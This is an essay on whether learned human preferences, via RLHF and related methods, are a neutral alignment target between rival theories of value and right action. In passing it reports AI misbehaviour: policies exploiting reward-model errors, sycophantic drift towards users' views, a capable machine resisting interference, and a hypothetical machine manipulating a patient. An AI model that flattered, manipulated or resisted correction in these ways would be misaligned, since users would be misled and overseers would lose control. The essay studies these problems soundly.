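# Whether learned human preferences are a neutral target for AI alignment across rival theories of value

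## Preference learning and the theories of value in dispute

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with people's values or intentions. Much of it relies on preference learning, in which developers record which options people choose or rank higher, then train a system to predict and produce what those people favour. A preference, in this sense, is an attitude that ranks one option above another. The method can work with such rankings alone, because people can often tell which of two answers is better even if they could not define a good answer.

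Suppose a man has finished his first novel and asks an AI assistant for a cover letter to send to forty literary agents tonight. He pastes in the opening chapter, which has a flaw that a month of revision would probably fix. He wants the letter, and it would please him to hear that the chapter is wonderful, but it would quite possibly be good for him to hear about the flaw before the agents find it. The assistant can do a little of each in one reply, but it has to put one first, and its training has already influenced which one it chooses.

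A developer who trains an AI system on comparisons does not have to decide in advance what matters most in a reply, because people rank the replies and the system learns from the rankings. Partly for this reason, some researchers recommend preferences as the alignment target, meaning what an AI system should promote or comply with. Preferences seem to spare the developer a choice between rival theories of what is good, though they may not.

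### How a model learns from comparisons

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but there is no formula for scoring a cover letter. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced the score with a human overseer who compared two short segments of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned to produce the kind the overseer preferred. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, and their recipe became the standard one.

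Preference learning proper comes after a preliminary stage in which the model learns to imitate good replies. A raw language model has learned only to continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a large raw model that received the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. To get a model that answers and stops, the InstructGPT team had contractors write good replies and trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.

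Preference learning begins with a person comparing two outputs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the replies of many language models. When asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that political positions change and a suggestion to check a recent source. The person picked the second reply. The training data include the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice, so the developer cannot tell from the record whether the person preferred the correct name or the careful manner. Preferences elicited this way can express anything from a passing liking to a considered judgement.

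Next, the developer fits a reward model, a function that gives every reply a number meant to reflect how strongly people prefer it. Usually this is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons, links the scores to the choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies, and P is the probability that a person picks A. If the scores are equal, P is one half. If 75% of people choose A, the odds are 3 to 1 and the score gap is ln 3, about 1.10. A gap of 2 corresponds to roughly 88%. The gap is the same whether three people in four prefer A or one wavering person would pick A three times in four.

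Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The penalty for each record is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. If A's score is 1.10 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.29 for a record in favour of A and 1.39 for a record in favour of B. When three records in four favour A, this gap gives the lowest average penalty. InstructGPT's reward model learned this way from labellers' rankings of replies to some 33,000 prompts.

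Both Lambert and Liu et al. point out that only the differences between scores matter. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so the comparisons fix no zero point. A developer can learn from them which of two replies people are more likely to prefer, and by what odds, but not whether either reply is good.

Finally, the developer trains the policy, which is the field's word for the model that writes the replies. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. No person labels anything at this stage. Since the reward model is only an approximation, a policy that chases its scores too hard may end up exploiting its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and maximise

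E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y a reply, π the policy in training and π_ref the model it started from. The first term is the average reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart, and β sets the price of moving.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to this problem. The new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). If two replies were equally likely at the start and have the reward gap of ln 3 from before, then at β = 1 the trained policy produces A by 3 to 1, the same ratio as people's preferences. At β = 0.5 the ratio is 9 to 1, and at β = 0.1 it is about 59,000 to 1. How often the minority's favourite still appears thus depends partly on people's preferences and partly on β, which the developer chooses.

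Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's replies to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they even preferred replies from a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

Two methods related to RLHF often come up in the same debates. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour, so this method does not need anyone to compare outputs. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same comparisons as RLHF but trains the policy on them directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

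Many reward functions fit the same comparisons, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the parallel point that many can produce the same behaviour.

RLHF is now only one of the methods developers use after a model's initial training. Lambert lists it alongside imitation of good replies and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Preference methods dominate where no such check exists, as with the novelist's letter and other matters of tone, style and what people find helpful.

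Preference learning uses preferences as data. The claim that an AI system should also aim to satisfy them is separate, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject it in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call an approach "preferentist" if it treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values and alignment as a matter of satisfying those preferences. A developer can train on comparisons without being a preferentist, for example by collecting them only as evidence about which replies are accurate.

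### What is good for a person

A theory of value is an account of what is good in itself, rather than good as a means to something else, as money is. Theories of wellbeing are theories of value about how well a life goes for the person living it. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count three main ones: hedonism, desire satisfactionism and objective list theories.

Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and badly to the extent that it contains pain, which here includes nausea, depression and itching. The standard test case is the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give a person unlimited pleasure through experiences of her choosing, but she would never again satisfy her desires in the real world. Many people judge that life in the machine would be much worse than life outside it. A hedonist has to disagree or explain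 the judgement away. In the novelist's case, a hedonist would weigh the pleasure of praise tonight against the longer-lasting pain of forty rejections.

Hedonists also disagree about what pleasure is. Some think it is a feeling common to all pleasant experiences. Others doubt that taking a hot bath and finishing a crossword share any such feeling, and hold that an experience is pleasant when the person having it likes or wants it. This second view brings hedonism somewhat closer to its nearest rival, the desire theory of value.

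The rival is desire satisfactionism, the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Its standard example is Stoicus, a character invented by the philosopher Fred Feldman. Stoicus wants peace and quiet as ends in themselves, with no episodes of sensory pleasure. He gets what he wants and dies content. His life is good according to desire satisfactionism, but a hedonist who cares only about sensory pleasure finds nothing good in it.

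Few defenders of the desire theory of well-being count every desire. Someone may want a slice of cherry pie without knowing that she is allergic to cherries, and the pie will do her no good. A common revision counts only informed preferences or desires, so that something benefits her if a version of herself who knew the relevant facts would advise her to want it. Derek Parfit raised a different problem by imagining a harmless, addictive drug that a person could take every morning. It brings neither pleasure nor pain, only a strong desire for the next dose, which is always available. The addict satisfies a strong desire every day, yet hardly anyone thinks his life is better for it. Chris Heathwood, a defender of the theory, responds that merely being disposed to pursue something is not enough, and that a desire counts only if its object genuinely attracts the person.

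On this theory, the novelist wants to send the letter tonight. Presumably he also wants to find a publisher, and he might well no longer want to send the letter tonight if he knew how doing so would affect his chances of finding one.

Objective list theories hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Knowledge, friendship and achievement appear on most lists. In a standard example from John Rawls, a gifted man wants only to count blades of grass, and he does so and enjoys every minute. The two previous theories imply that his life is going very well. Objective list theorists think it lacks most of what makes a life worth having. Critics ask why the list contains these items and no others, how much each one weighs, and how something could be good for a person who feels nothing for it. The theory implies that the novelist benefits simply from knowing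 about the flaw, even if the knowledge spoils his evening and he never fixes the chapter.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat perfectionism as a version of the objective list theory that explains where the list comes from. On this view, a good life for any creature consists in developing and exercising the capacities that make it the kind of creature it is. They quote the philosopher Dale Dorsey, who says the best life for a cat is the one in which it exercises whatever makes it a cat. For humans, the usual candidates include reasoning, making things and living with others. A perfectionist would judge the replies by how much each helps the man become a better writer.

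### What ought to be done

An account of what is good for the novelist does not settle how anyone should treat him or what he may ask for. Suppose he asks the assistant to say in the letter that one of his stories won a prize, when it only made the shortlist. No agent will check, and the claim would improve his chances, so it may well be good for him. Whether the assistant ought to write it is a separate question, which belongs to theories of right action.

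Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, counting everyone it affects. Once a utilitarian has chosen a theory of wellbeing, finding the right act is a matter of calculation, though a very difficult one. Other theories of right action do not reduce to promoting what is good.

In Kantian ethics, an act is wrong if the person could not will the principle behind it as a law for everyone. Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he will not keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises and the trick would stop working. Inventing a prize fails the test for the same reason. How much anyone gains or loses from this particular lie does not affect the result.

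Rights-based theories start from claims that individuals hold against others, who may not override those claims just to increase the total good. In the textbook example, a town official could prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man. Simply counting lives favours framing him, but doing so would violate his rights. In the letter case, the agents arguably have a claim not to be deceived. The manuscript belongs to the novelist, so he also has a claim to send it out tonight, even if that is a mistake.

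In virtue ethics, the right act is what a person of good character would do, and no formula determines what that is. An honest and kind friend would presumably leave out the prize and find a way to mention the chapter, and how bluntly she did so would depend on the man and the timing.

Religious ethics is a large family of theories. In many of its forms, an act is right because God commands it or a sacred law requires it, and some duties are owed to God rather than to any person. Most readings of the commandment against false witness rule out the invented prize. Fasting is a purer example of a duty to God, since a believer may keep a fast because she owes it, even if she does not enjoy it and it does nothing for her health. Religious traditions also have their own views about what is good for people, such as closeness to God, which would not fit easily on most secular lists.

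People can agree about what is good for someone but disagree about what it is right to do, or the reverse. Two friends of the novelist might both think that a month's delay would be best for him, while only one of them thinks it acceptable to stall him for his own good. Two others might agree that nobody should write the false line but have no common view about what makes a life go well. The dispute over preferences as an alignment target involves both questions because the training data reflect judgments about both. A labeller might rank the truthful letter first because she thinks the lie would eventually catch up with the novelist, or because she thinks lying to the agents is wrong whatever it brings him, and the data would record the same ranking in either case.

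## What it means for an alignment target to be neutral

Someone who calls preferences a neutral alignment target could mean any of four things: that the target mentions no disputed good, that people can accept it whatever they think is good, that pursuing it does not favour one theory's goods over another's, or that everyone had an equal say in choosing it. A writer can easily argue for one of these and then claim another.

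Suppose the novelist belongs to a writers' association that is buying an AI assistant for its members, and a committee of four has to decide what the assistant should aim at. The chair is a desire satisfactionist. The others are a hedonist, an objective list theorist who cares most about knowledge and achievement, and a religious believer who thinks people owe it to God to be truthful. The chair suggests that the assistant should give each member the reply that member prefers, where preferring a reply means being disposed to choose it.

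### Four senses of neutrality

A target is neutral in content if its wording names no contested good. The chair's proposal is neutral in this sense because it doesn't mention pleasure, knowledge or God, while "maximise members' pleasure" is not. This kind of neutrality is easy to achieve, since "follow the instructions on the card in my pocket" has it too, even if the instruction on the card is "maximise pleasure".

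A target has justificatory neutrality if supporters of each rival theory can accept it for reasons that their own theory gives them. The chair can accept his proposal more or less unconditionally, since it comes almost directly from his own theory. The others can accept it only under conditions that might not hold. The hedonist can accept it if writers mostly choose replies that make them happier over time, and the objective list theorist can accept it if writers are decent judges of advice. For the believer, it depends on what happens when a member chooses the letter with the invented prize in it.

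A target has outcome neutrality if the results of pursuing it do not systematically favour what one theory counts as good over what the others count as good. Suppose that after a year the members are cheerful, have sent off their manuscripts whenever they felt like it, and write no better than before. The chair and the hedonist have reason to be satisfied. The objective list theorist does not, even though she accepted the target at the start.

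A target is procedurally neutral if every view had an equal say in choosing it. One vote for each of the four would be enough, provided that nobody's view was left out.

A target can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the committee votes three to one to maximise members' pleasure because two of the voters in favour want to go home. The procedure is neutral but the content is not, and those two have no reason from their own theories to accept the result. Or suppose the chair orders the assistant never to invent facts, without consulting anyone. The procedure is not neutral, but all four can accept the order. The objective list theorist values knowledge, the believer believes she owes God the truth, and the other two may think that lies tend to be discovered and do members more harm than good.

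The content of "Help members finish good books" is not neutral, because it names achievement, which a hedonist does not consider good in itself. She can still accept the target, because finishing a book pleases most people. An assistant that answered every request with random words would presumably favour no theory's goods over any other's, but she and the other three would all vote against it.

### The argument about the neutral state

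Political philosophers have already debated what neutrality means for the state. Many liberals hold that a state should be neutral between conceptions of the good, rival views about what makes a life worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out several versions of this principle. One forbids the state to promote the good unless the people under its authority consent, and another forbids it unless there is a societal consensus. A third forbids the state to justify its actions by appealing to conceptions of the good that reasonable people dispute.

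Charles Larmore defends neutrality as a form of respect. In his view, because people can think and act on reasons, respecting someone means insisting that political principles be as justifiable to her as to us, which requires everyone to argue from common ground. Critics reply that respecting a person differs from respecting her current opinions, which she can revise. A government that favoured a better way of life and openly gave its reasons would arguably be treating her as someone who can revise them. Martha Nussbaum answers that people's doctrines are so deeply part of their search for meaning that a state that denigrates the doctrines suggests that the people are less worthy. The committee could have the same disagreement. The objective list theorist might say that an assistant shows the novelist more respect by leading with the flaw and explaining it than by giving him the praise he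 would choose.

It is also surprisingly hard to say what a neutral policy would be. Alan Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, considers legislators who give one church special privileges. They have no idea whether its doctrines are true, but they hope that an association with the majority religion will lend the state some authority. Neither their aim nor their reason involves any judgment about the religion's value, yet many people would call the policy plainly non-neutral. (What Patten calls neutrality of justification concerns the state's own reason for a policy. Justificatory neutrality, as defined above, concerns whether each of the other parties has a reason to accept it.)

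Judging the policy by its effects would explain what is wrong with it, but almost every other policy would fail the same test. Boring and unpopular conceptions of the good do worse under basic liberties than they would under a system that locked people into them. A fair distribution of income is hard on people with expensive tastes. Few liberals think the state owes anyone compensation for these effects. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper on building responsible AI, reports that John Rawls also thought neutrality of effect was impossible and said the idea must be abandoned.

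Patten's own proposal, neutrality of treatment, compares what the state does for or against each option, not how each option fares. Suppose a local authority opens a field to team sports and lets any group book it. Most people in the area want to play softball, and too few want to play cricket to hold a game. The authority has treated the two sports equally, though in practice it has helped only one. If it taxed one group's equipment at 15% and the other's at 25%, it would be treating them unequally, even if nobody switched sports.

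Developers might find this standard attractive because they control how a system treats people more directly than they control what happens to those people. But a system can treat all its users alike and still favour one theory of value. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, describe assistants that drift towards whatever view the user has just expressed. Across all users, the replies reproduce the full spread of opinion, but each person mostly hears her own opinion back. In their small test, two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, tended to shift towards the user's view on contested questions, and seldom for good reasons. They admit that people also disagree about which reasons are good.

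If the association's assistant praised every member's chapters in this way, no member could complain that it had treated someone else better. The objective list theorist could still complain that nobody was learning anything, while a hedonist might not object.

Perfectionists reject state neutrality and think governments should sometimes favour better ways of life. George Sher argues that promoting the good is no less legitimate for a government than for a private individual. He also thinks that neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient for social stability or for preventing abuses of power. Joseph Raz adds that strict neutrality would put many cherished parts of a culture at risk, because they need political support to survive.

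Patten replies that the policy is unfair to people who will not take to the better way of life however much the government encourages it. They pay for the policy anyway, and their own way of life becomes more expensive and less rewarding as others leave it. Patten thinks this always gives the state a reason to be neutral, though other reasons can outweigh it. For example, a modest subsidy that saved opera from vanishing would probably be worth a little unfairness.

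Patten derives neutrality from a particular liberal value, that people should have a fair opportunity to live by the conception of the good they actually hold. He does not claim that this foundation is itself neutral. So the fact that the case for a neutral alignment target rests on liberal values is not a strong objection to it, though people who reject those values may see no reason to want such a target.

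### Whether an AI system can be neutral at all

Raz raised a more basic doubt in a section of *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) called "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality". Noriaki Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, summarises the argument that helping and not helping can each be neutral or non-neutral, so neither guarantees neutrality. Suppose two members of the association are competing for the same grant, and only one asks the assistant to improve her application. Helping her improves her chances at the other applicant's expense, while refusing preserves any advantage he already had, such as a sister who is a professional editor.

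*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of argument to language models. It is about political opinions rather than theories of value, but several of its points carry over. A moderate position between left and right is itself a political position, so it is not neutral. Similarly, a theory that gave equal weight to pleasure and satisfied desires would be a third theory for people to disagree about, not a neutral point between hedonism and desire satisfactionism. Doing nothing tends to favour the stronger side. Even if a developer had no opinions, the training data and the people who curate it would introduce some bias.

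They advise approximating neutrality and offer eight techniques. When someone asks a contested question, a model can refuse, give a related answer that avoids the point, present every reasonable view, or answer and label its own bias. A developer can also make the whole system respond the same way to everyone, match it to each user's outlook, or publish a description of its leanings. The last technique relies on having many systems with different biases. All of these have drawbacks. *Embracing Contradiction* summarises an evaluation of nine models on 7,314 political queries, in which refusal scored 100% on safety but poorly on usefulness. Presenting several views was fair but risked overwhelming the reader.

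Fisher and colleagues draw on Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", but Iwasa reports that Raz thought we could not even approximate it. The two claims may be compatible. Departures from neutrality can be larger or smaller once somebody has fixed a baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise. In the grant case, the baseline could be an assistant that helps everyone who asks, or no assistant at all. A refusal departs from the first baseline but not from the second. Anyone who claims that a target is "nearly neutral" therefore has to specify the baseline.

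### Consensus and truce

Equal effects are probably impossible to achieve, but people who disagree about the good may still agree on principles. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, starts from the claim that free societies will always contain conflicting doctrines about the meaning and purpose of life, and that only oppression could keep everyone agreed on one of them. He therefore looks for principles of justice that cover only a society's main institutions. An overlapping consensus exists when people with opposing religious, philosophical and moral doctrines all affirm such principles from within their own doctrines. In his model case, some citizens support the basic liberties because their faith teaches toleration, and others because they accept the moral philosophy of Kant or Mill. A third group supports them without a wider doctrine, because its members think that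 the political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

A truce can look like agreement on principles from outside. Two hostile states may keep a treaty for years because neither would gain by breaking it, and each would break it if that changed. Rawls calls this a modus vivendi. His historical example is the sixteenth century, when Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Any toleration between them lasted only until one side became dominant. Rawls's test is whether the supporters of each view would keep to the principles if their own side gained power.

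The committee could fail this test. Suppose the hedonist gains sole control of the assistant. If she keeps the chair's target, she presumably accepted it on its merits, but if she replaces it with "maximise members' pleasure", she had accepted it only because she lacked the votes. Her theory gives her no obvious reason to keep the chair's target, since members' choices mattered to her only as a guide to what pleases them, and she might now have a better guide.

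Rawls had a similar worry that utilitarians might have a reason to leave the consensus. Unless something limits what citizens desire or prefer, restricting a few people's liberties might be the best way to raise total welfare. He hoped that utilitarians could support the liberties indirectly, as a means to the greatest welfare.

John Gray considered Rawls's overlapping consensus an illusion because people's conflicts of value extend to justice itself, as Ferrara explains in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*. A modus vivendi may be the most that politics can offer, but it seems a riskier basis for AI. Such a truce lasts only as long as the balance of power does, and a sufficiently capable system could upset that balance.

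### Which sense alignment needs

An alignment target does not need neutral content, since people can share a target that includes a contested good, such as finishing books. A neutral procedure for choosing the target matters more, because people have a legitimate complaint if someone else chose it for them. But a neutral procedure is not enough, because a fair vote can produce a target that half the voters have no reason to support.

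Alignment plausibly needs justificatory neutrality that holds even under great optimising power. The hedonist accepted the chair's target for an assistant that writes letters because people's choices among letters are a fair guide to their happiness. A far more capable system would search much more widely for things that people will choose, and some of these might bring them no pleasure at all, like Parfit's addictive drug, which people strongly want but do not enjoy. The target's wording would be the same, but the hedonist would no longer have her reason for accepting it, so it would not be common ground for such a system.

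The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes minimalist from maximalist conceptions of alignment. Minimalists want to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, while maximalists want to align it with the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. Gabriel himself looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could regard as fair. A minimalist target limited to safety is attractive because hardly any theory of value welcomes a catastrophe.

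Aiming only for safety leaves most of the original problem unsolved. The assistant still has to put either the praise or the flaw first, and both replies are safe. A model that refuses every difficult question can be perfectly safe and still far from what would be best for anyone. People also disagree about what counts as harm beyond the obvious cases. The objective list theorist might think that a year of flattery harms a writer, while the hedonist might think it depends on whether he enjoyed it. So safety is a sensible minimum, but people use preferences mainly to choose among options that are already safe.

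Others would also demand equal outcomes. An objective list theorist who had a reason to accept the target will find little comfort in that if knowledge and achievement then decline for twenty years. A system used by millions might also leave a way of life with too few followers to survive, much as Patten fears a perfectionist state would. These are good reasons to watch outcomes, but equalising them would require a common measure. Someone would have to decide how much knowledge is worth an hour of pleasure, and any exchange rate would favour some theory. Treating lopsided outcomes as a warning is more realistic. If one theory's goods keep losing out, its supporters have probably lost their original reasons for accepting the target.

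### Neutral between which theories?

Suppose the committee tries again and adopts "do what is best for each member". The chair, the hedonist and the objective list theorist can all accept it, because each can interpret "best" according to their own theory. But they may agree on little more than the wording. As Rawls says of principles of justice, agreeing on them is worthless unless people also agree on how to tell what they require.

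The believer's more serious objection is that the assistant would have to invent a prize if that were best for the member, as it might well be. Kantians and rights theorists would also object, because the target is neutral between theories of wellbeing but takes sides on whether wellbeing is all that matters. A target based on preferences raises the same difficulty. The believer may prefer that the assistant never lie, but she does not think that her preference makes lying wrong, or that lying would be right if enough people preferred it.

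Nobody proposes to be neutral between all views. Patten excludes conceptions of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination, since someone who holds one would be demanding for himself what he denies to others. Steven Wall's proposal, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, restricts neutrality to ideals that reason cannot rank as better or worse than one another. Perfectionists can accept this version, but it would not help the committee much, because its members would first have to agree that reason cannot rank their theories, and each of them may think that it can.

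Neutrality also raises the question of who counts. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, take up Rawls's idea that a political conception of the person must avoid claims that reasonable people could reject, including disputed claims about the mind. They argue that such a conception cannot require sentience. An AI system that felt nothing could therefore in principle be a person, if it had the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They do not believe any current system has both. Trying to stay neutral about the mind thus leads to a conclusion that hedonists would find hard to accept. According to hedonism, one of the main theories of wellbeing, nothing can go well or badly for a being that feels nothing.

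### Questions to ask of a target

Anyone who claims that a target is neutral should be able to answer the following questions. A bad answer to a question about reasons rules the target out, but a bad answer to one about wording does not necessarily do so.

1. Which theories is the target supposed to be neutral between? Do they include rights-based and religious views, or only theories of wellbeing?
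2. Does the wording name a good that supporters of one of these theories dispute?
3. Does each theory give its supporters a reason to accept the target, and do they all mean the same thing by it?
4. Would they keep to the target if they gained the power to impose their own?
5. Would their reasons still hold if a very capable system pursued it?
6. Does pursuing it systematically favour one theory's goods, and compared with what baseline?
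7. Did every view have the same say in choosing it?

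## The argument that preferences are common ground

To persuade the other three members of the writers' committee, the chair needs an argument for preferences that does not begin from desire satisfactionism, his own theory of wellbeing. The best one available goes roughly like this:

1. People disagree about what is good in itself, and they will still disagree when developers have to choose what their AI systems should aim at.
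2. Every plausible theory of value gives some weight to what people prefer.
3. Developers can train a system to predict people's preferences without first settling which theory is right.
4. A target that supporters of every theory can accept is better than a target that some of them must reject.
5. So developers should align AI systems with people's preferences.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Critics of premise 2 argue that preferences matter only indirectly on most theories, since people usually prefer things because they already think them good. They also doubt that preferences would matter in the same way once a very capable system searched for whatever people will choose. Critics of premise 3 point out that recorded choices include mistakes and passing moods, and that a developer who corrects for these may need a view about what is good. Some critics accept premise 4 but think that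 a different target, such as human rights or agreed rules for each kind of AI system, would be more widely accepted. Others reject the conclusion because people's preferences conflict, and every way of combining them favours some people over others.

There is also a gap between premises 2 and 4. A doctor gives weight to a patient's temperature, but she would not accept "keep the thermometer at 37°C" as the aim of treatment, because wrapping the thermometer in a cold flannel would achieve it. Likewise, a theory can give preferences some weight without giving its supporters a reason to accept them as the whole target. Premise 2 therefore has to make the stronger claim that every plausible theory gives its supporters enough reason to accept preferences as the system's target.

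The chair can still make a decent case that members' preferences are a more widely acceptable target than the alternatives. Everyone on the committee thinks that what a member wants counts for something, whereas "maximise members' pleasure" has little appeal for the believer and "serve God" has none for the hedonist.

### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is probably the best-known advocate of preferences as a target for AI, though his main concern is control rather than neutrality. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he gives the example of social media algorithms that maximise clicks, which can do better by making users more predictable than by showing them what they like. He expects a much more capable machine with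 a slightly wrong objective to acquire resources and resist interference.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposes three principles for designing AI. The machine's "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences", it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its evidence about them comes ultimately from how people behave.

The second principle is meant to keep the machine under control. Suppose an assistant could email the novelist's letter to all forty agents without asking him. It estimates a 60% chance that he wants this. Sending the letter is worth 10 to him if he does and −10 if he doesn't, so the average value of sending it at once is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking him first raises the average to 0.6 × 10 = 6, because he will stop the assistant if he doesn't want the letter sent. (This assumes that he knows what he wants and that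 asking has no downside.) An assistant that was certain of his preferences would gain nothing by asking. Russell reports a general result of this kind, that a machine uncertain about human preferences never has a positive incentive to stop people switching it off.

This is a good reason to build uncertain machines, but a weaker reason to choose preferences as the target. A machine that aimed at people's pleasure and did not know what pleased them would also have some reason to ask, though perhaps less, because people tend to know what they want better than what they will enjoy.

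Russell's reasons for using the word "preferences" are closer to the chair's argument. Critics had asked him whose values he would put into the machines. In a passage that Gardels reprints from the book in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says that the question comes partly from an ambiguity in the word "values". In ordinary speech, values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas. In economics and AI, value roughly means utility, a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He wants the technical meaning, so that machines bring people the right pizza and don't accidentally destroy the human race. He prefers the word "preferences" because it "seems to steer clear of judgmental preconceptions about morality".

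This is a claim only that the target's content is neutral, which gives nobody a reason to accept the target. Russell might not mind, since he says he does not want machines to resolve moral dilemmas and that they could get most dilemmas wrong without a catastrophe. That would reassure someone whose main fear is extinction, but not the believer, who cares whether the assistant lies to literary agents.

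Russell wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer. He says there could in principle be a separate predictive model for each of the billions of people on Earth, and he thinks this is not too much to ask when Facebook already keeps more than two billion profiles. He adds that an AI that summed everyone's utilities would reflect the plurality of their values. A preference in this sense ranks whole lives, so it is much broader than a labeller's choice between two replies. A Facebook profile seems closer to the labeller's choice.

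Preferences about whole lives can include most of what the rival theories count as good. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Russell responds to the worry that his approach would eliminate human autonomy. He says that people do not want to become feeble and dependent in the long run, so a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie their shoelaces. By the same reasoning, the novelist's assistant might start with the flaw in his chapter, because he would prefer the life in which he becomes a good writer. The objective list theorist would have much less to object to in an assistant that did this.

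But behaviour is poor evidence of preferences about whole lives, since nobody ever chooses between two whole lives. The objective list theorist could also worry about what happens if people stop wanting the things on her list. In the same interview, Russell discusses E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine looks after everyone and people do little except listen to lectures, and he calls such a future a disaster. He also thinks that curiosity and skill survive largely because they are useful, and might decay quickly once they are not. If so, later generations might prefer the life in Forster's story, and Russell's first principle would give a machine no obvious reason to prevent it. Russell could answer that people alive now prefer that it not happen, but he would then have to explain why their preferences outweigh those of the people who will live that life. He lists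 changing preferences as an open problem.

### What each theory can accept

Theories of value and of right action give preferences quite different jobs, so their supporters would accept the target on different terms.

| View | What preferences do in it | When its supporters could accept the target |
|---|---|---|
| Desire satisfactionism | Satisfying them is what makes a life go well | Almost always, at least for informed preferences |
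| Hedonism | They are evidence of what a person enjoys | While people mostly prefer what pleases them |
| Objective list theories | They are evidence of which goods a person lacks or could attain | While people are decent judges of those goods |
| Kantian ethics | Choosing is an exercise of autonomy, which others owe respect | If the system treats a choice as a decision to respect |
| Liberal views based on rights | They settle matters that are a person's own to decide | While the preferences concern her own life |
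| Religious ethics | They can express conscience, or a freedom to choose that God gave people | If no preference can permit what the religion forbids |
| Any view, in a standoff | A deal over them avoids a fight about whose theory rules | Until one side expects to win |

The first three views are about wellbeing, and the chair can probably get their supporters to agree on what an ordinary assistant should aim for. People have spent their lives finding out what they enjoy and what they are good at, so they know more about this than an assistant that has just met them. A hedonist or an objective list theorist could therefore reasonably tell the assistant to follow people's preferences, except when those preferences are obviously mistaken.

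Kantians are harder to include. In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) imagines someone who refuses a medical treatment because she fears the pain, though she knows it would be good for her overall. Wright worries that a machine built on Russell's model would decide she really wants the treatment and force or manipulate her into having it. If she strongly preferred not to be manipulated, the machine would soothe her fears until she stopped protesting, as one might with a child who won't take her medicine. A Kantian machine would first respect her refusal, then help her with the fear.

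In most cases both machines would talk to her about the pain. If talking fails, the machine that maximises preference satisfaction would weigh her refusal against her other preferences, such as living a long and healthy life, while the Kantian machine would treat it as a limit on what anyone may do to her. Russell could reply that most people want the final say over their own bodies, and that a machine would learn to give this preference enormous weight. A Kantian might be content with how such a machine behaves, but Wright would still object that it values her choice only as a means to her overall good.

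Of the reasons to target preferences, peace requires the fewest concessions from any theory of value, but a peace deal might not treat people equally. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* suggests that preference utilitarianism might resolve moral disagreements, and points out a tension between weighting the sides by their power and weighting them by their numbers. Suppose ten wealthy members pay for the association's assistant and the other three hundred only use it. The ten deserve extra weight if the target is meant to stop anyone walking out, because the assistant would not survive without them, but not if it is meant to respect everybody's choices. The chair therefore cannot offer peace and respect as interchangeable reasons for the same target, because they support different targets when a group's power is out of proportion to its size.

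### What economists meant by preferences

Economists moved from pleasure to preferences long before AI developers did. In 1871, William Stanley Jevons understood utility as happiness, the balance of pleasure over pain, and explained what people buy as an attempt to maximise it. As John Harsanyi recounts in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, economists since Vilfredo Pareto, and particularly since John Hicks in 1939, have treated utility as just a convenient way to represent preferences.

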